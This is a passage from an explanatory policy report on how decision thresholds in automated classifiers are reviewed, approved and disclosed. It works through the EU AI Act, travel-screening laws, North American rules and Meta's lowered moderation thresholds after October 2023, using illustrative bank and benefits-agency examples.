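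Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, with "regular systematic review and updating". The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Since the provider runs this process, a software company may end up deciding how many false positives a benefits agency's claimants should put up with.

Article 9(8) comes closest to mentioning an enforcement threshold. It requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which probably means pass marks, such as wrongly flagging no more than 1% of innocent cases. Threshold B would pass because it wrongly flags 0.2% of them, while A would fail because it flags 2%. But a provider could run the test at B and sell the software to an agency that uses A, unless the instructions rule that out.

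Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy that stays consistent over the system's life, and the provider must state that level in the instructions for use. Whether accuracy has stayed consistent can depend on which measure the provider chose. If violations fell by half, A's precision would drop, but a provider that had declared only recall and the false positive rate could correctly report no change.

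The Act doesn't set a review interval, but providers can set one in two places. Article 17(1)(d) requires them to specify how often they will run their tests, and Article 13(3)(e) requires the instructions to state how often the system needs maintenance. A provider could use the instructions to tell deployers to retest the threshold every four months. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions and use them as the basis for monitoring the system. As with HSBC's internal guide, a supervisor could then enforce a timetable that the law doesn't set, but a provider can also leave the timetable vague.

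Providers must also collect evidence from systems in use under a post-market monitoring plan (Article 72). The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply, to publish guidance and a template for these plans. The template would be a good place to ask for a sample of unflagged cases.

Under Article 26(5), deployers must monitor their systems and report problems, but this duty doesn't cover "sensitive operational data" held by law enforcement. British police treat their face-search threshold as too sensitive to disclose, and an EU force might try to do the same. Forces that search recorded images for faces must send regulators a yearly report on their use of the technology under Article 26(10), but the article doesn't require the report to include the threshold.

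Human oversight under Article 14 applies to individual cases. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. For face recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless national or EU law considers this disproportionate for police or border work. An officer who rejects 40 wrong matches a day is using these powers as the Act intends, but they don't entitle the officer to have the threshold raised.

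Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and update the assessment if they consider that something in it has changed (Article 27). Going from B to A would multiply the number of innocent people flagged by ten, which ought to count as a change in the risk of harm. But the required contents of the assessment don't mention thresholds, and the agency decides whether an update is due. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a standard questionnaire. Including a question there about the current threshold and its error rates would make such changes harder to overlook.

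### Is a new threshold a substantial modification?

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change legally becomes the provider (Article 25(1)(b)), and the system needs a new conformity assessment (Article 43(4)), the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements.

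CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a regulation think tank, describes a case very close to threshold revision. A retailer's personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to change how the software weighs job applicants' qualities and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though nobody has changed the code or the training data. The paper leaves the case open and asks the Commission for guidance. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the research series support or input, and companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition, but the case still shows a real gap in the law.

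Suppose a benefits agency buys software that its provider assessed at threshold B, then lowers the threshold to A. The provider supplied the threshold control, so it must have foreseen that customers would use it, but it never assessed the software at A. The purpose is unchanged, so the remaining question is whether a tenfold rise in false positives affects compliance with the requirements on accuracy and risk. It probably does, at least if the instructions gave error rates only for B.

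However, if every change of threshold counted as substantial, an agency would have to take on a software company's legal duties before it could raise its threshold, even if fraud had fallen and too many of its flags had become false. Most agencies would probably leave the threshold where it was. If no change of threshold counted as substantial, an agency could go from B to A without any outside check.

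A sensible middle course is to treat a new threshold as a substantial modification when it moves the error rates outside the range the provider tested and declared. This fits the rule of thumb that CERRE draws from the Commission's general guide to product law, under which a modification is substantial if it goes beyond the original risk assessment, raises the level of risk and calls for new protective measures. The same guide doesn't require repeating tests on unaffected parts of a product, so an agency that lowered its threshold would need new error rates but could reuse the old cybersecurity tests.

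CERRE suggests that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, like those already in EU guidance on medical software. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, a deployer that wants to move a threshold outside the tested range should first get the provider's view in writing.

### Changes planned in advance

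A provider can avoid the problem by planning for threshold changes in the original assessment. It could test the software at A, B and a few points between them, and state that customers may use any threshold that wrongly flags at most 2% of innocent cases and catches at least 50% of violations. An agency could then move the threshold between A and B as fraud rises and falls. Setting the threshold below A would require a new assessment.

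The Act also has a specific exception for systems that "continue to learn" after launch. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which doesn't sound like a manager moving a threshold by hand. A planned threshold change would instead have to rely on the general definition, which excludes anything foreseen or planned in the assessment. (The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the provision containing the exception, doesn't yet include the 2026 amendments, so providers should check the wording in the Official Journal.)

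CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the original assessment. It could be broad enough to cover every possible threshold, in which case no threshold change would trigger a review. Whether anyone would object depends on the type of system. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for public benefits, check their own compliance. Face recognition providers must involve an outside assessor if no harmonised standards or common specifications are available. That could still be the case in late 2027 if the remaining standards are delayed again. For police systems, the supervisory authority carries out the assessment.

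A planned change to one system can also unintentionally shift a threshold in another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise an alarm if they get worse after it. The second system bases each patient's alarm threshold on the first system's rating. When the first system's provider recalibrates its model, as its approved plan allows, some patients' alarm thresholds move too. This may happen without either system undergoing a substantial modification. An organisation that feeds one classifier's output into another should therefore retest both thresholds after changing either classifier.

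### Travel screening in the EU

Two EU laws on screening travellers are more specific about who sets the criteria. One is Regulation 2018/1240, which covers ETIAS, the EU's system for authorising visits by people who don't need a visa. Article 33 describes the ETIAS screening rules as an algorithm that compares applications with "specific risk indicators", such as combinations of age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation.

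The Commission specifies the risks and must review them at least every six months. A central unit at Frontex, the EU border agency, turns them into indicators. The unit must assess each indicator before use, evaluate it afterwards, and consult a screening board drawn from national authorities, Frontex and Europol. The six-month limit applies only to the Commission's list of risks, so an indicator that flags too many people could stay in place much longer without breaching that limit. National officials must assess each flagged application individually.

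The Passenger Name Record Directive (2016/681) covers the booking data that airlines send to national police units. Article 6(4) requires those units to set and regularly review the criteria for picking out passengers, in cooperation with the authorities that use the results. Staff must review each match individually.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly. The judgment cites figures showing that at least five out of six people the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court held that the requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. The same reasoning would presumably bar software from changing its own threshold.

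The Court also said the purpose of the regular reviews is to use experience to reduce false positives as far as possible. Reviewers who followed only that instruction would keep raising the threshold, since a system that flags nobody has no false positives. New York's rule for banks tends to favor a lower threshold, and neither the Court nor the rule sets a cost ratio.

### Canada and the United States

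Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, describes it as a sliding scale, with heavier obligations for riskier systems. A department must publish an impact assessment before it launches a system, then update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes (section 6.1). It must also monitor results on a schedule (section 6.3). Like the mixed rule recommended earlier for the bank, the directive requires reviews both on a schedule and after certain changes, but each department chooses its own interval. It is also unclear whether lowering a threshold changes a system's "scope" or only the number of people it affects.

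Memo M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Section 4 requires agencies to test these systems before use, complete an impact assessment and keep monitoring them, with "periodic" human review. The previous memo, M-24-10, required human review at least once a year and after significant modifications. This review requirement has loosened in the same way as bank guidance.

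M-25-21 has a strong sanction, because an agency must stop using a high-impact system that fails to meet the minimum practices, but the agency can grant itself a waiver. It might also argue that a tool for choosing whom to investigate does not count as high-impact, because the investigator's findings are the principal basis for any penalty.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted Recommendation 2024-5 on algorithmic tools in enforcement in December 2024. Agencies don't have to follow it. Karanicolas's report for the Conference calls for audits of systems in use and plans to retire those that fail. It also criticizes existing rules for lacking clear performance standards or working definitions of words such as "fair" and "safe". An auditor can't decide that a system should be retired for flagging too many innocent people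 unless someone has set a limit.

The First Step Act is stricter about timing. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3631(b), the Attorney General must review and validate the federal prison risk system every year and publish the result. The review must compare reoffending rates among "similarly classified" prisoners from different demographic groups. The law doesn't mention cut points, but a proper review can hardly avoid examining them, because they determine which prisoners share a category. Most federal prisoners are eventually released whatever their category, so reviewers can also see how people on both sides of a cut point behave after release.

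These reviews have led to changes. The one published in December 2021 reported scoring errors in the tool, PATTERN, and differences in how well it predicted reoffending across racial groups. In 2022 the Justice Department introduced a corrected version with new cut points, which put more prisoners in the minimum- and low-risk categories. Prisoners in those categories can use credits earned in programmes to leave prison earlier. Because the department changed the scoring and the cut points together, the totals alone don't show how much of the shift came from the cut points.

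Washington State's 2020 face recognition law (chapter 43.386 of its code) requires state and local agencies to publish an accountability report before using the technology and to update it every two years. The report must explain how the agency will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%. This comes close to setting a tolerated error rate in law, but whether a system exceeds 1% depends on which error the agency counts. In the British laboratory test, Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.85 had a false positive rate below 1% overall, but its miss rate and its false positive rate for black women were both above 1%.

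The Washington law also requires vendors to let outsiders test their software. If a test reveals a material and unfair difference between groups, the vendor must act on a plan to reduce it within 90 days. Raising the threshold might be the easiest way to do that, though the agency would then find fewer of the people it is looking for.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who reviews | What | How often | Trigger | Sanction | Thresholds named? |
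|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 | Provider | Risks and performance | Regularly, no interval | New evidence from use | Fines | Only for tests |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Operation of the system | As the instructions require | Signs of risk or a serious incident | Fines | No |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Whoever makes the change | The modified system | No interval | Substantial modification | Fines | No |
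| ETIAS, Article 33 | Commission; Frontex unit | Risks; indicators | Six months for risks, no interval for indicators | None set | None specific | No |
| Passenger data, Article 6(4) | National police units | Screening criteria | Regularly, no interval | None set | Each country decides | No |
| Canadian directive | Department | Impact assessment and results | On the department's schedule | Change in functionality or scope | Internal measures | No |
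| M-25-21 | Agency | High-impact AI | Periodically, no interval | Changes that monitoring detects | Stop using the system | No |
| Recommendation 2024-5 | Agency | Enforcement tools | No interval | None set | None, as it is advice | No |
| First Step Act | Attorney General | Prison risk system | Every year | None set | None specific | No, but it names risk categories |
| Washington State | Agency | Accountability report | Every two years | Unfair test results, for the vendor | None specific | No, but it names a 1% error rate |

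Under the AI Act, breaching most of these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But Article 99(8) lets each member state decide to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. A country could therefore exempt its police and benefits agencies from fines, even though they make many of the decisions that the high-risk rules are meant to control.

### Whether the reviews happen

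Public audits suggest that many agencies don't properly check their systems. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that forecast where crimes were likely to happen. The auditors chose the nine, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. Still, these were established systems at large national bodies, which should be better at checking them than a small town council.

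The Dutch tax authority had already shown what can happen without an effective review. For years its childcare benefits system used applicants' nationality as one sign of possible fraud. In December 2021 the country's data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. By then the authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, for reasons that went well beyond the algorithm. With a better threshold, the system would have flagged fewer families, but nationality would still have been an unfair reason to suspect them.

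In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the IRS had not finished documenting the technical specifications and other parts of the AI models it uses to choose tax returns for research audits. These audits include returns that ordinary enforcement would leave alone, so they are the IRS's form of below-threshold testing. If later staff can't reconstruct how the models chose the sample, they will struggle to estimate how much tax evasion the IRS misses.

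These audits found weaknesses in testing and documentation, but they don't show how often agencies revise thresholds or whether a legal deadline would help. The First Step Act is more encouraging. Its yearly review requirement led to published reviews, and the Justice Department acted on their findings. The deadline probably helped, as did the duty to publish, which let outsiders see the errors and press for a correction.

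### What a review can leave out

Suppose a benefits agency must review its system every year and uses threshold A with a cost ratio of 10. Fraud has fallen by half since the last review. The agency finds that recall and the false positive rate are unchanged, and correctly reports that the system is working as designed. But the agency did not consider threshold B, which is now better than A.

A yearly review also leaves the agency free to change the threshold between reviews. If it handles 100,000 cases a month, passes a review at B in January and moves to A in February, it will flag about 19,600 more innocent people by the end of December. Some of the rules above have a trigger that might apply, but only if someone decides that a new threshold counts as a change to the system.

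The agency can also make the threshold look better than it is by checking only flagged cases, or by testing a strict threshold and using a looser one. Even if a review avoids these problems, reviewers can't judge whether the error rates are acceptable unless there is an agreed limit on them or an agreed way to weigh wrongly flagged cases against missed ones.

Lawmakers could fix much of this without setting a threshold in law. They could require each review to include error rates at the current threshold, a higher one and a lower one, with missed cases estimated from a random sample of unflagged cases. The agency would then have to explain why it prefers its current threshold to the other two. Any change that takes the error rates outside the range in the last review should trigger a new one.

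## Approving, recording and publishing a change

In most systems, an operator can change the threshold by typing a new number. Soon after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta changed several thresholds for posts and comments from the region. It described the changes as temporary, but didn't say whether it had reversed them in its progress reports over the next two years on its human rights work there. A written procedure requires somebody to justify a change, check its results and end it on time, though it can't guarantee a good threshold.

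### Steps for one change

1. Someone proposes the new threshold in writing and gives the evidence for it.
2. The proposal estimates how both kinds of error will change, overall and for the groups most affected.
3. The organisation runs the new threshold alongside the old one without acting on it.
4. Someone other than the proposer approves or rejects the change.
5. The organisation records the decision, its date and the version of the model.
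6. If the change is temporary, the record states when it ends.
7. Someone compares the results with the estimate.

The trial takes less work when the threshold is going up. A bank using threshold A has already flagged every payment it would flag at the higher threshold, B, so it has all the cases it needs to judge the move. A bank that wants to move from B down to A has to check payments that it has been letting through.

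Returning to an old threshold also counts as a change. Under this procedure, British police chiefs would have had to estimate the effect on both types of error again when they reversed their 2024 increase within about a month.

The date and model version matter most when something goes wrong. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). An organisation that stores each case's score and knows which threshold and model were in use at the time can find and correct the decisions from such a period.

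Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes similar steps for new models. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, starts using it only when it consistently beats the existing system, and monitors its accuracy afterwards. The page doesn't mention who must approve a new threshold for a model already in use.

### A record for moving from A to B

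Suppose fraud has halved at the bank in the running example. The bank uses threshold A with a cost ratio of 10, and its analysts propose moving to B. The dates, job titles and age figures below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Threshold for automatic blocks moves from A to B |
| Model | Payment classifier, version 4.2 |
| Reason | Frauds have fallen from 1,000 to 500 per 100,000 payments |
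| Cost ratio | 10, unchanged |
| Trial | September 2026, on 100,000 payments, with no effect on customers |
| Payments between A and B | 150 frauds among 1,941 payments (7.7%, margin 6.5% to 8.9%); blocking is worthwhile only at 9.1% or more |
| Payments below A | 2 frauds in a random 2,000, so no sign that fraudsters have adapted |
| Honest payments blocked | From 1,990 to 199 per 100,000 |
| Frauds missed | From 100 to 250 per 100,000, or 180 with the condition below |
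| Effect on groups | Customers over 70 make 15% of payments but would suffer 70 of the 150 extra missed frauds |
| Proposed by | Head of fraud analysis, 5 October 2026 |
| Approved by | Chief risk officer, 12 October 2026 |
| Condition | Staff review payments by customers over 70 that score between A and B, about 340 per 100,000 |
| In force | From 19 October 2026, with no end date |
| Check | By 19 December 2026, on 650 payments that score between A and B |
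| Next review | 19 February 2027, or earlier if a trigger requires it |
| Past cases | Remove fraud warnings from honest customers' accounts if the payment scored between A and B after fraud fell |

The estimate has to cover separate groups because a change can affect them differently. For customers over 70, threshold B would spare 270 honest payments and miss 70 more frauds, or about four payments spared for each extra fraud missed. For everyone else, it would spare 1,521 and miss 80 more, or about 19 for each. At a cost ratio of 10, B is the better threshold for most customers but not for those over 70.

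The condition deals with this for $2,040, the cost of reviewing 340 payments at $6 each. If the reviewers make no mistakes, it prevents $21,000 in missed frauds. The bank's lawyers would have to confirm that the bank may treat customers differently by age.

The December check is smaller than the trial. A sample of 650 payments would contain about 50 frauds if nothing had changed. That is enough to detect a doubling in the share of frauds, but not to measure the share as precisely as in the trial.

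### Temporary changes

In an emergency, there may be no time for a trial. An organisation can let a duty manager change the threshold immediately, provided someone more senior approves the change within a day or two and it expires after, say, 14 days. Keeping it longer would require a new decision based on the latest evidence.

An emergency change to the threshold should expire automatically. If someone has to decide to end it, that person risks being blamed for any violation that gets through afterwards, while nobody is likely to be blamed for leaving it in place for another week. If it expires automatically, the people who want to keep it have to justify doing so.

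### Meta's comment filters after 7 October 2023

*Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, Wall Street Journal, 2023) reported that hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram after the attack. Meta normally hid a comment if its system was at least 80% certain that it broke the rules. It cut this threshold to 40% in parts of the Middle East, which *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023) lists as Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. Hateful comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold to 25% only there.

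If Meta's scores were calibrated, each threshold implies a cost ratio:

| Threshold | Wrongly hidden comments judged as bad as one missed hateful comment |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 3 |

Normally, then, Meta treated wrongly hiding a comment as four times as bad as leaving a hateful one visible. In the Palestinian territories, it came to treat it as only a third as bad, a twelvefold change. The change could be reasonable during a war, when a threat is more likely to lead to violence. Hiding a comment is also much milder than banning an advertiser, for which Meta required 95% certainty.

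The first cut also has a more technical justification. If hateful comments suddenly become more common, a score calibrated in quieter times underestimates the chance that a comment is hateful. By the base-rate correction, if the odds of a comment being hateful had risen sixfold, a comment scored at 40% would be as likely to be hateful as one scored at 80% had been before. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises the Journal's article, mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments. If that figure covers only hateful comments, and ordinary comments didn't increase much, Meta may hardly have changed its standard. If it covers all comments, it doesn't support the cut.

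The second cut is harder to justify. According to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere. The same correction would support a 25% threshold if the odds of a violation were twice as high there as in the other places. But the correction works only if the scores are equally reliable everywhere, and the Journal reported that Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic. Meta could have tested this by having people who speak the dialect check about 400 comments that scored between 25% and 40%.

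Without such a test, Meta risked hiding many more innocent comments by Palestinians to bring down the number of hateful ones. Some employees objected in an internal forum for Muslim staff. Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world, but one employee wrote that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment".

Meta had also not been using its classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the system to work properly, according to a Journal passage quoted by The Intercept (2023). A proposal required to list the effects on different groups would have had to mention this disparity. Someone might then have asked for more Hebrew-speaking reviewers before Meta lowered the Palestinian threshold again.

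The figures of 80%, 40% and 25% became public because someone showed internal documents to the Journal. In December 2023, the office of Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, used them in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg to accuse Meta of holding Palestinian users to a stricter standard.

### The removal thresholds

Meta also lowered thresholds for removing posts. These changes covered different content from the comment filters and had harsher effects. A third change affected recommendations.

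| What Meta changed | Where | Effect above the threshold | New level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comment filters | Five countries and territories | Hides the comment | 40%, then 25% for the Palestinian territories |
| Classifiers for four content policies | Israel and Gaza, all languages | Removes the content | Not published |
| Limits on recommending posts | Instagram and Facebook | Stops recommending the post | Not published |

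The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, says the four policies cover graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying. For safety, Meta wanted to miss fewer violating posts when it had too few reviewers to check everything, and it accepted that it would also remove more posts that broke no rules.

The Oversight Board examined the change in December 2023, in two cases that it decided within 12 days. Its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned an Instagram video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, with injured and apparently dead children. Meta's software removed the video. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal because its classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. No human at Meta looked at the video before the Board selected the case. Meta then concluded that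 it should have left the video up, and restored it behind a warning screen.

The Oversight Board said the lower threshold may have contributed to the mistake. But lowering the threshold may have made no difference, since a video that the classifiers rated with high confidence might have exceeded the old one too. The case is stronger evidence against using the same kind of score to decide both the removal and the appeal.

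The Oversight Board accepted that a company may temporarily put safety ahead of free expression in a crisis, if the restriction is proportionate. But it held that safety did not justify erring towards removing graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. Such removals can also keep vital information from people in danger. The Board pointed out that circumstances had changed by the time of the video, in the second week of November. Right after the attack, Hamas had been using social media to broadcast its atrocities. By November, journalists had little access to Gaza, and ordinary people's videos were an important source of news.

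If the lower thresholds had been set to expire every 14 days from 7 October unless renewed, Meta would have had to decide on 4 November whether to keep them, shortly before the hospital video appeared. Instead, it still had not restored the earlier levels on 11 December, after 65 days.

Meta did reduce one harm in advance. Repeated removals normally add "strikes" to an account and can lead to its suspension, but Meta withheld strikes when it automatically removed a video for matching one already judged to break the rules. The Board thought this helpful but insufficient, because people still could not share the information.

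The Oversight Board's decision to overturn a removal binds Meta only on the posts it covers. The Board made no new recommendations, as Meta pointed out in a statement quoted by PBS. It repeated three earlier ones: to preserve evidence of atrocities, to recheck banked images and videos when users often appeal successfully against their removal, and to tell users when software has acted against them. None of these required Meta to restore the thresholds or set an end date.

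### What Meta did next

Meta told a UN working group that it tries to keep temporary measures, including changes to its thresholds, "time limited and proportionate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*. Its progress reports on human rights in Israel and Palestine, Meta (2024) and Meta (2025), don't mention an end date for the lowered thresholds. Those reports respond to recommendations about an earlier conflict, in May 2021, so the omission doesn't prove that the thresholds stayed low. But people in the region can't tell from the reports which standard applied to their posts, or for how long.

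Meta addressed one source of errors in November 2024, when it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to reviewers likely to understand the dialect. But in 2025 it stopped work on more specific explanations for users who receive strikes, citing higher priorities.

In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would need "a much higher degree of confidence" before removing content, and that it would act on less serious violations only after a user reported them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes a company post saying that Meta would also stop most demotions, which make a post less visible, and require greater confidence for the rest.

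Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide precision figures, 11 months after the announcement. Over 90% of removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta has said that its mistakes in the United States fell, but without a worldwide figure from before the change, nobody outside the company can calculate how much precision improved worldwide.

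The share of views that go to violating content, which Meta calls "prevalence", stayed about the same for most policies, so the higher thresholds may have prevented many mistakes without exposing users to much more of this content. But measured prevalence rose in the third quarter of 2025 for bullying on Facebook and for graphic violence on both platforms. Meta largely attributed this to new training and procedures for its reviewers, which affected how they labelled samples. When a company changes its threshold and its way of measuring misses in the same year, the two effects are difficult to separate.

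In 2026 Meta began moving some enforcement to more advanced AI models. It says a person will still make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. But in June the Oversight Board said that a ban raised "serious questions" about due process, as MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports.

### How much to publish

Organisations often refuse to publish a threshold because people might use it to avoid detection. This argument is strong for a fixed cash limit but weaker for a classifier, because a scammer who learns that Meta acts at 80% still doesn't know how their own post will score.

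Publication of the bare number doesn't help the public much either, since a threshold means little without its error rates. An organisation can choose between several kinds of disclosure:

| What it discloses | What outsiders can judge | What an offender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | Whether it has changed | Little, without access to scores |
| Error rates | Whether the errors are acceptable | The chance of getting through |
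| Rule for setting it, such as a cost ratio | The value judgment | Almost nothing |
| Past thresholds, after a delay | Whether past changes were justified | What used to get through |
| Everything, but only to an overseer | Little, unless the overseer reports | Nothing |

For most systems, it seems best to publish the rule and the error rates now, and past thresholds after perhaps six months. When an organisation makes an emergency change, it should announce at once where the change applies and when it ends, even if it keeps the new threshold secret. The announcement is also useful if it leads offenders to post fewer threats.

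On 13 October 2023, Meta announced that it had temporarily lowered the threshold for limiting recommendations, according to Human Rights Watch. People at least knew about the change and could object to it.

In an earlier opinion, the Oversight Board asked Meta to explain publicly how it sets the thresholds for leaving content alone, sending it to a reviewer or removing it. Meta marked this request as complete in its report for the second half of 2024. But by Meta's own description, the thresholds it explained were for restricting or disabling accounts. For its classifiers, it pointed to a general page on enforcement technology, and the January 2022 version of that page doesn't explain how thresholds are chosen.

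The Board has also asked for error rates by country and language for each policy. Meta was instead preparing an overview of its accuracy data to share with the Board in confidence. This would help the Board ask informed questions, but the Board can't make Meta change a threshold, and users can't see whether the Board got good answers.

### What platforms have to report

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish reports on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, the largest platforms must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language. Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 (Meta, 2025) follows these articles but states that some of its data could not be limited to Facebook.

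The Act doesn't require platforms to publish their thresholds or define what counts as an error. A platform might count only the removals it reverses on appeal, which could greatly understate its error rate. In the original example, threshold A flags 2,780 cases, of which 1,980 (71%) are innocent. If only a tenth of the innocent people appeal, and all of them win, the organisation reverses 198 decisions and can report an error rate of 7%.

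Meta's worldwide precision figures don't have this problem. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers check a sample of the content Meta has acted against and decide whether it broke the rules. A second person may check a case, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta both chooses and judges the sample, so an outside check would make the results more convincing. The figures also cover only the "majority" of Meta's enforcement actions.

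In the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was therefore a mistake. In late 2025 Meta instead emphasised that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which could still be more than 100 million mistakes a quarter because people post hundreds of billions of items in that time.

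Judging a platform by precision alone also rewards it for raising its threshold, because precision doesn't count the violations the system misses. Meta's prevalence figures partly make up for this. On Facebook, about 0.20% of views in the second quarter of 2026 were of violent or graphic content that broke the rules, up from about 0.15% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to world events. That may be right, but higher thresholds would also increase prevalence, and a dated record of threshold changes would help outsiders tell the two causes apart.

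None of these figures would have revealed the problem in October 2023. A worldwide average can't show what happened to comments from the Palestinian territories, and figures broken down by official EU language exclude Arabic and Hebrew. A platform that sets a special threshold for one region should publish error rates for that region.

### People judged under the wrong threshold

An organisation's duty to people affected by a wrong threshold depends partly on whether it should have known the threshold was wrong. It didn't necessarily treat anyone carelessly if the threshold was right when chosen and became wrong as conditions changed. But if it ignored its own tests or used a faulty model, it should review every decision the mistake could have affected.

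In both cases, decisions that are still causing harm should come first. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments a month and moved to B four months after fraud fell. In those four months, it blocked about 7,200 honest payments that B would have let through. Most of those customers probably paid another way, and the bank can't undo the delay. But if it also closed some of their accounts or left fraud warnings on their records, it can still correct that.

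An organisation could simply restore every hidden comment that scored between the two thresholds. If Meta put its threshold back to 80%, a new comment that scored 50% would stay visible, so there would be little reason to keep an old one hidden. Some of the restored comments would be hateful, but Meta would also be leaving up new ones like them. A closed account or a police investigation has more serious consequences, so a person should examine each case.

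Meta has accepted a similar duty for changes to its policies. In December 2025, it said it would keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure that no ban was based on a policy that no longer exists. It seems just as reasonable to reconsider bans based on a threshold that Meta no longer uses.

When a threshold was too high, the people harmed are the victims of violations the system missed. The organisation has to search old data to find them, as U.S. Bank did in its look-back.

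People also need to know that a system has acted against them. Human Rights Watch documented over 300 cases in late 2023 in which users could not appeal because the appeal system didn't work properly. People whose posts became less visible often received no notice, and Meta told Human Rights Watch that users could appeal against demotions only in the EU.

These cases come from a larger set of 1,050 in which Meta suppressed peaceful posts, all but one supporting Palestinians. Human Rights Watch collected them by asking the public for examples, and warns that they may not be representative. The posts came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English, so the special thresholds for Israel and Gaza can't explain most of the cases. They are better evidence of failures in notice and appeal than of the effects of the lower thresholds.

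The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* argues that people should be told why their post was removed and whether a human or a machine decided, and should be able to explain the context, for example that they were condemning the violence in a video. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires much of this. Platforms must give reasons for removing or demoting a post and disclose any use of automation in the decision. They may not decide a complaint by automation alone, which is how Meta decided the complaint over the hospital video.

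The Act gives people at least six months to complain. This may be too short if a platform removes someone's post and finds a year later that the threshold it used was wrong. The platform should then notify everyone affected and let them appeal again, with the time limit starting from the notice.
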